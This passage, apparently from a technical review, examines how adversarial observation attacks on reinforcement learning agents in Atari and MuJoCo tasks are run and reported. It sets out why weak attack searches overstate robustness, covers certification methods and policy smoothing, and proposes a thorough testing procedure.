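| SA-DQN, RoadRunner | 1 | 46,440 | 45,032 | 40,422 | 43,856 | 45,946 | 38,652 |
| RADIAL-DQN, RoadRunner | 1 | 39,102 | 41,584 | 41,824 | 42,330 | 42,014 | 38,214 |
| RADIAL-DQN, RoadRunner | 3 | 39,102 | 23,766 | 9,808 | 35,598 | 18,994 | 1,366 |
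| RADIAL-DQN, BankHeist | 3 | 1,060 | 1,011 | 801 | 460 | 1,023 | 397 |

At three grey levels, the RADIAL-DQN agent in RoadRunner kept a quarter of its score under MinBest but only 3% under PA-AD. The standard deviation under PA-AD was 3,354, more than twice the average score. Scores in this game cannot be negative, so the agent must have scored close to zero in most episodes and done well in a few.

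In the same row, MinBest with momentum left the agent with 35,598. MinQ, which the table omits, left it with 39,866. Random noise did more damage than either attack. If a gradient search does less damage than random noise, the search has failed, and its result is not evidence of robustness.

RADIAL also produced a robust agent in the same game. This agent, trained with A3C, a relative of A2C, scored 30,854 points without an attack and 29,768 under PA-AD at three grey levels. Its score without an attack was about a fifth below that of the RADIAL-DQN agent.

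No attack had any visible effect on the SA-DQN agent in BankHeist. This result has independent support, because Zhang and colleagues had already proved that over 98% of such an agent's actions could not change within this budget. However, both defences trained their agents in simplified versions of the games. The agents saw one frame instead of four, and the SA-DQN agents had at most six actions, which leaves an attacker fewer options.

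In the full version of BankHeist, an A2C agent trained against MinBest scored 948 points without an attack and 813 under MinBest at three grey levels. It scored 843 under SA-RL and 521 under PA-AD. Testing the agent only with MinBest would have missed most of this damage, and adding SA-RL would not have revealed it, because SA-RL learns little from images.

### How a poor search imitates a robust agent

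A learned attack can fail because the agent is robust or because the attacker trained badly, and the return looks the same in both cases. Sun and colleagues measured how often attackers train badly. They trained both learned attacks against an ordinary Walker2d agent, whose natural return was 4,472, using 216 combinations of learning rates, exploration bonus and PPO clipping threshold.

With SA-RL, only one of the 216 combinations reduced the return to between 1,000 and 2,000. Most left it between 4,000 and 4,500, where it would be without an attack. With PA-AD, about 10% of the combinations reduced the return to between 500 and 1,000, and another 10% to between 1,000 and 2,000.

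A tester who tried 100 of the SA-RL combinations at random would have had a 46% chance of finding the one that worked. With PA-AD, ten random combinations would have given roughly a 90% chance of getting a return below 2,000. The test covered only one victim on one task, and its designers were promoting PA-AD, but it shows that a single SA-RL run with default settings can make a fragile agent look almost invulnerable.

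Zhang and colleagues had already guarded against this by training 100 to 200 SA-RL adversaries and keeping the most damaging one. They varied the adversary's learning rates between 0.3 and 3 times a reference value, tried two exploration bonuses, and either reduced the learning rates during training or kept them constant.

Every adversary gives a valid upper limit on an agent's robustness, and the lowest limit is the most informative, so reporting the result from the strongest of many adversaries is the right rule. This rule has three drawbacks.

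The first is computing time. At the speed Sun and colleagues measured, training 150 SA-RL adversaries one after another on Ant, for one agent at one budget, would take about 30 days on one graphics card.

The lowest average score among many adversaries also tends to be too low by chance. Suppose 150 adversaries are all equally strong, single episodes vary with a standard deviation of 1,000, and the tester runs 50 episodes with each. Each average has a standard error of about 141, and the lowest of the 150 will typically be about 370 points below the true value. The tester can remove this bias by rerunning the chosen adversary on new episodes and using only those to estimate the score.

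A comparison of defences is fair only if the search is equally thorough for each. In the 2021 experiments, the reference learning rates for testing ATLA agents came from the adversaries those agents had trained with, while the rates for the other agents came from the agents' own training. The ATLA agents may therefore have faced adversaries similar to those they had already learned to resist. This might help explain why PA-AD, a different kind of attack, lowered their returns so much further.

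### Why one attack is not enough

Even with a thorough search, the attack that is stronger on average can do less damage to a particular agent. Zhang and colleagues tested 28 agents with both Robust Sarsa and SA-RL in 2021. Robust Sarsa, the one-step attack, did more damage to five of them, all on Walker2d or HalfCheetah, and four of the five had trained with some form of ATLA. For example, the full ATLA agent on HalfCheetah earned a reward of 5,058 under SA-RL and 4,806 under Robust Sarsa. Similarly, SA-RL did more damage than PA-AD to the PA-ATLA agent on Hopper.

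*On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* provides enough data to estimate how much error a tester introduces by leaving attacks out. Its main comparison covers 20 agents, one for each combination of five training methods and four tasks, under six attacks. The last column below gives the largest error among the 20 agents, measured against the lowest return under all six attacks.

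| Attacks run | Agents for which this finds the lowest return | Largest overestimate |
|---|---|---|
| Robust Sarsa only | 3 | 4,204 |
| SA-RL only | 7 | 2,359 |
| PA-AD only | 10 | 953 |
| SA-RL and PA-AD | 17 | 388 |

PA-AD was the best single choice, but for half the agents another of the six attacks produced a lower return. Running both learned attacks removed most of the error. Robust Sarsa did the most damage in the remaining three cases, which included the BARPO and WocaR agents on Hopper. All these errors are minimum estimates, because an attack outside the six might have done more damage.

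The choice of attack can also reverse a ranking of defences. These are the returns of the four robustly trained Hopper agents:

| Training | Robust Sarsa | SA-RL | PA-AD | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WocaR | 1,171 | 1,452 | 2,124 | 1,171 |
| BARPO | 1,340 | 1,728 | 1,908 | 1,340 |
| RADIAL | 1,307 | 993 | 1,696 | 993 |
| SA-PPO | 1,407 | 1,476 | 1,286 | 1,286 |

WocaR ranks first under PA-AD and last under Robust Sarsa, while SA-PPO does the opposite. BARPO has the highest minimum, but it is effectively tied with SA-PPO. Its lead is only 54 points, and the standard error of the difference is about 40 points, given 50 episodes and a standard deviation of 282 for the SA-PPO agent under PA-AD.

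### Numbers that flatter an agent

Sun and colleagues rank agents by their average return across all attacks, which hides the worst case. The SA-PPO agent on Ant averages 2,855, but PA-AD reduces its return to −1,296. An attacker would choose the most damaging attack rather than a random one, and a tester could raise the average by adding weak attacks.

The percentage of return lost is also misleading on its own. In *On the Tension*, the agent that had trained against the strongest adversary on Ant lost only about 4% of its return under attack, while the BARPO agent lost 44%. But the first agent earned so little without an attack that BARPO's lowest return was still over 1,000 points higher. A robot that barely moves has little return to lose, so a report should give the return without an attack and the lowest return under attack in absolute terms.

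### A lower limit from the policy alone

The theorem from which Zhang and colleagues derived MaxDiff can, at least in principle, provide a guaranteed minimum for an agent's value under attack, which attacks themselves cannot. The minimum is the agent's natural value minus the theorem's limit on the lost value.

An agent might have a natural value of 80, with γ = 0.99 and rewards between −1 and 1. If no permitted observation shifts its action probabilities by a total variation distance of more than 0.001, its value under any attack is at least 80 − 19.8 = 60.2. If the limit is 0.003, the guaranteed minimum drops to 20.6. At 0.01, the bound is about −118, which is uninformative because the value can't fall below −100 anyway.

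The limit is this loose because the theorem makes no assumptions about the environment, so it must cover one where any single mistake is fatal. Suppose an agent earns 1 per step on a narrow ridge, and any wrong move drops it into a pit where it loses 1 per step forever. Without an attack, its value is 100. If false observations give it a 0.1% chance of a wrong move at every step, its value falls to about 82. This loss of 18 is close to the limit of 19.8, so no theorem that ignores the environment could give a much tighter limit. In most tasks, mistakes do less harm, and the limit is far higher than the actual loss.

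The condition is also very strict for simulated robots. If the agent adds normally distributed noise to a torque, shifting the average torque by only 2.5% of the noise's standard deviation produces a distance of 0.01. If the agent always takes its average action, as in Sun and colleagues' MuJoCo tests, the distance is 1 whenever a permitted observation changes the action, leaving no guarantee.

### Proving that actions cannot change

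A different approach is to prove, for one state at a time, that no permitted observation changes the agent's action. For an agent with a finite list of actions, the steps are:

1. Describe the whole perturbation set as a range for each input, such as 0.50 to 0.51 for a pixel.
2. Pass these ranges through the network layer by layer, replacing each nonlinear unit with simple upper and lower bounds. The result is a range that must contain the agent's estimate for each action, whatever the attacker does.
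3. Compare the ranges. If the best action's estimate is at least 5.0 and no other action's can exceed 4.8, the action is certified.

The ranges are wider than the values the attacker can really reach, and the excess grows from layer to layer. If the calculation had given at least 4.6 for the best action and at most 5.1 for another, the certificate would fail even if no attack existed. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained some SA-DQN agents to keep these calculated ranges narrow. They trained others against perturbations found by gradient search. Each cell gives the natural return, the return under a ten-step MinBest attack, and the share of actions certified at a budget of one grey level:

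| Game | Trained with calculated bounds | Trained with gradient search |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 / 21 / 100% | 21 / 21 / 0% |
| Freeway | 30 / 30 / 100% | 33.9 / 23.7 / 0% |
| BankHeist | 1,235 / 1,232 / 98.4% | 1,245 / 1,006 / 0% |
| RoadRunner | 44,638 / 44,732 / 47.5% | 34,032 / 20,402 / 0% |

The second Pong agent won every point under attack even though none of its actions were certified, so a missing certificate doesn't mean an agent is weak. In Freeway, the guarantee lowered the certified agent's score by about four points compared with an ordinary agent.

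The certificates agreed with PA-AD's later results. PA-AD could not harm the BankHeist agent, but it reduced the RoadRunner agent's score by 17%. More than half of the RoadRunner agent's actions were uncertified, although the MinBest test in 2020 had found no weakness in that agent.

A high rate of certified actions does not guarantee any particular return. If an episode has 1,000 decisions and 98.4% are certified, the attacker may be able to change the other 16. After the first change, the game can enter uncertified states that the test never visited. With six actions at each of the 16 decisions, there are up to 6¹⁶, or about 2.8 trillion, ways to play them. The guarantee extends to the score only when every action is certified, as in Pong and Freeway, and even then it covers only the episodes tested.

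### Guarantees for a whole episode

In 2020, Zhang and colleagues considered it impossible to certify an agent's return on most tasks, because the dynamics and rewards are too complex. Two methods from 2021 certify the return under restrictions.

*CROP*, by Wu, Li and colleagues, smooths a DQN agent's value estimates by averaging them over random noise, which makes it possible to calculate which actions an attacker could trigger in a given state. The method follows each of these actions to the next state, repeats the calculation there, and takes the lowest total reward on any branch of the resulting tree. In a game without randomness, this total is a lower limit on the return from the chosen starting position. The tree stays manageable only if the attacker has few choices or the episode is short.

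*Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, by Kumar, Levine and Feizi, avoids the tree. The agent adds its own normally distributed noise, with standard deviation σ, to every number it observes. If it then reaches some target score with probability p when nobody attacks, it still reaches that score under attack with probability at least

Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − τ / σ )

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The attacker's limit τ applies to the straight-line size of all its perturbations in the episode taken together. With p = 0.95, an attacker with τ = σ can reduce the probability to 74% at most, and one with τ = 2σ to 36%. The guarantee holds even if the attacker adapts its later perturbations to what has happened so far.

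The total limit is a poor match for the per-step budgets in most experiments. On Hopper, an attacker that shifts all 11 readings by 0.075 at each of 1,000 steps uses

0.075 · √(11 × 1,000) ≈ 7.9

The readings typically vary by only about 1. Noise that large would already make the task very difficult, yet the guaranteed probability would still be practically zero. The method is more useful against brief faults. In either case, the guarantee applies to the agent with the added noise, which may perform worse than the original. Developers also have to estimate p from sampled episodes.

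For the standard MuJoCo tasks and perturbation budgets, useful lower limits on an agent's reward under attack are largely missing, so conclusions about robustness depend on how hard someone has tried to break the agent.

### A sound test

The failures above suggest the following procedure:

1. Fix the perturbation set before testing, and justify it by the errors or attacks the agent might face. Test several budgets, including one so large that any agent that relies on its observations should fail. If the agent survives even that, suspect the attack.
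2. Attack the complete system, including any rounding, filtering or memory. State what the attacker can see.
3. Run random noise, several one-step attacks including one based on action values, and both kinds of learned attack. Use more gradient steps against robustly trained agents than against ordinary ones.
4. Train new adversaries for each agent and each budget, with the same number of settings for every defence in the comparison. Record how the lowest return falls as the number of adversaries grows. If it is still falling at the end, the search was too short.
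5. Look for impossible results. The optimal attack never weakens as the budget grows, so the lowest return at a small budget is a valid upper limit at a larger one too. If the agent appears to do better at the larger budget, the search there has missed something.
6. Run the most damaging adversary again on new episodes, and report the average, the spread and the number of episodes.
7. To compare training methods, train many agents with each, using different random seeds, and report the median and the range. To approve one agent for use, test that agent, because the median of its siblings may be quite different.
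8. Publish the natural return, the lowest attacked return and any proven lower limit, together with the agent and the adversaries, so that others can try to lower the number.

### What recent papers do

Practice in 2025 and 2026 varies widely. *On the Tension*, from December 2025, follows much of this procedure, running 50 episodes per attack and reporting medians and lowest returns. It uses the 2021 set of six attacks, with PA-AD in place of Snooping. Its main comparison uses a single budget per task, the same as in 2021, so results can be compared across papers, but it doesn't show how quickly each agent deteriorates beyond that budget.

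Other recent tests are thorough in some respects but limited in others. Nakanishi and colleagues varied the adversary's learning algorithm but ran only 20 episodes per result. The main tests in *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* covered a range of budgets but used a single one-step attack. Venkatesh and colleagues varied what the attacker could see. The comparison in *CIVA* averaged results over only five episodes per attack.
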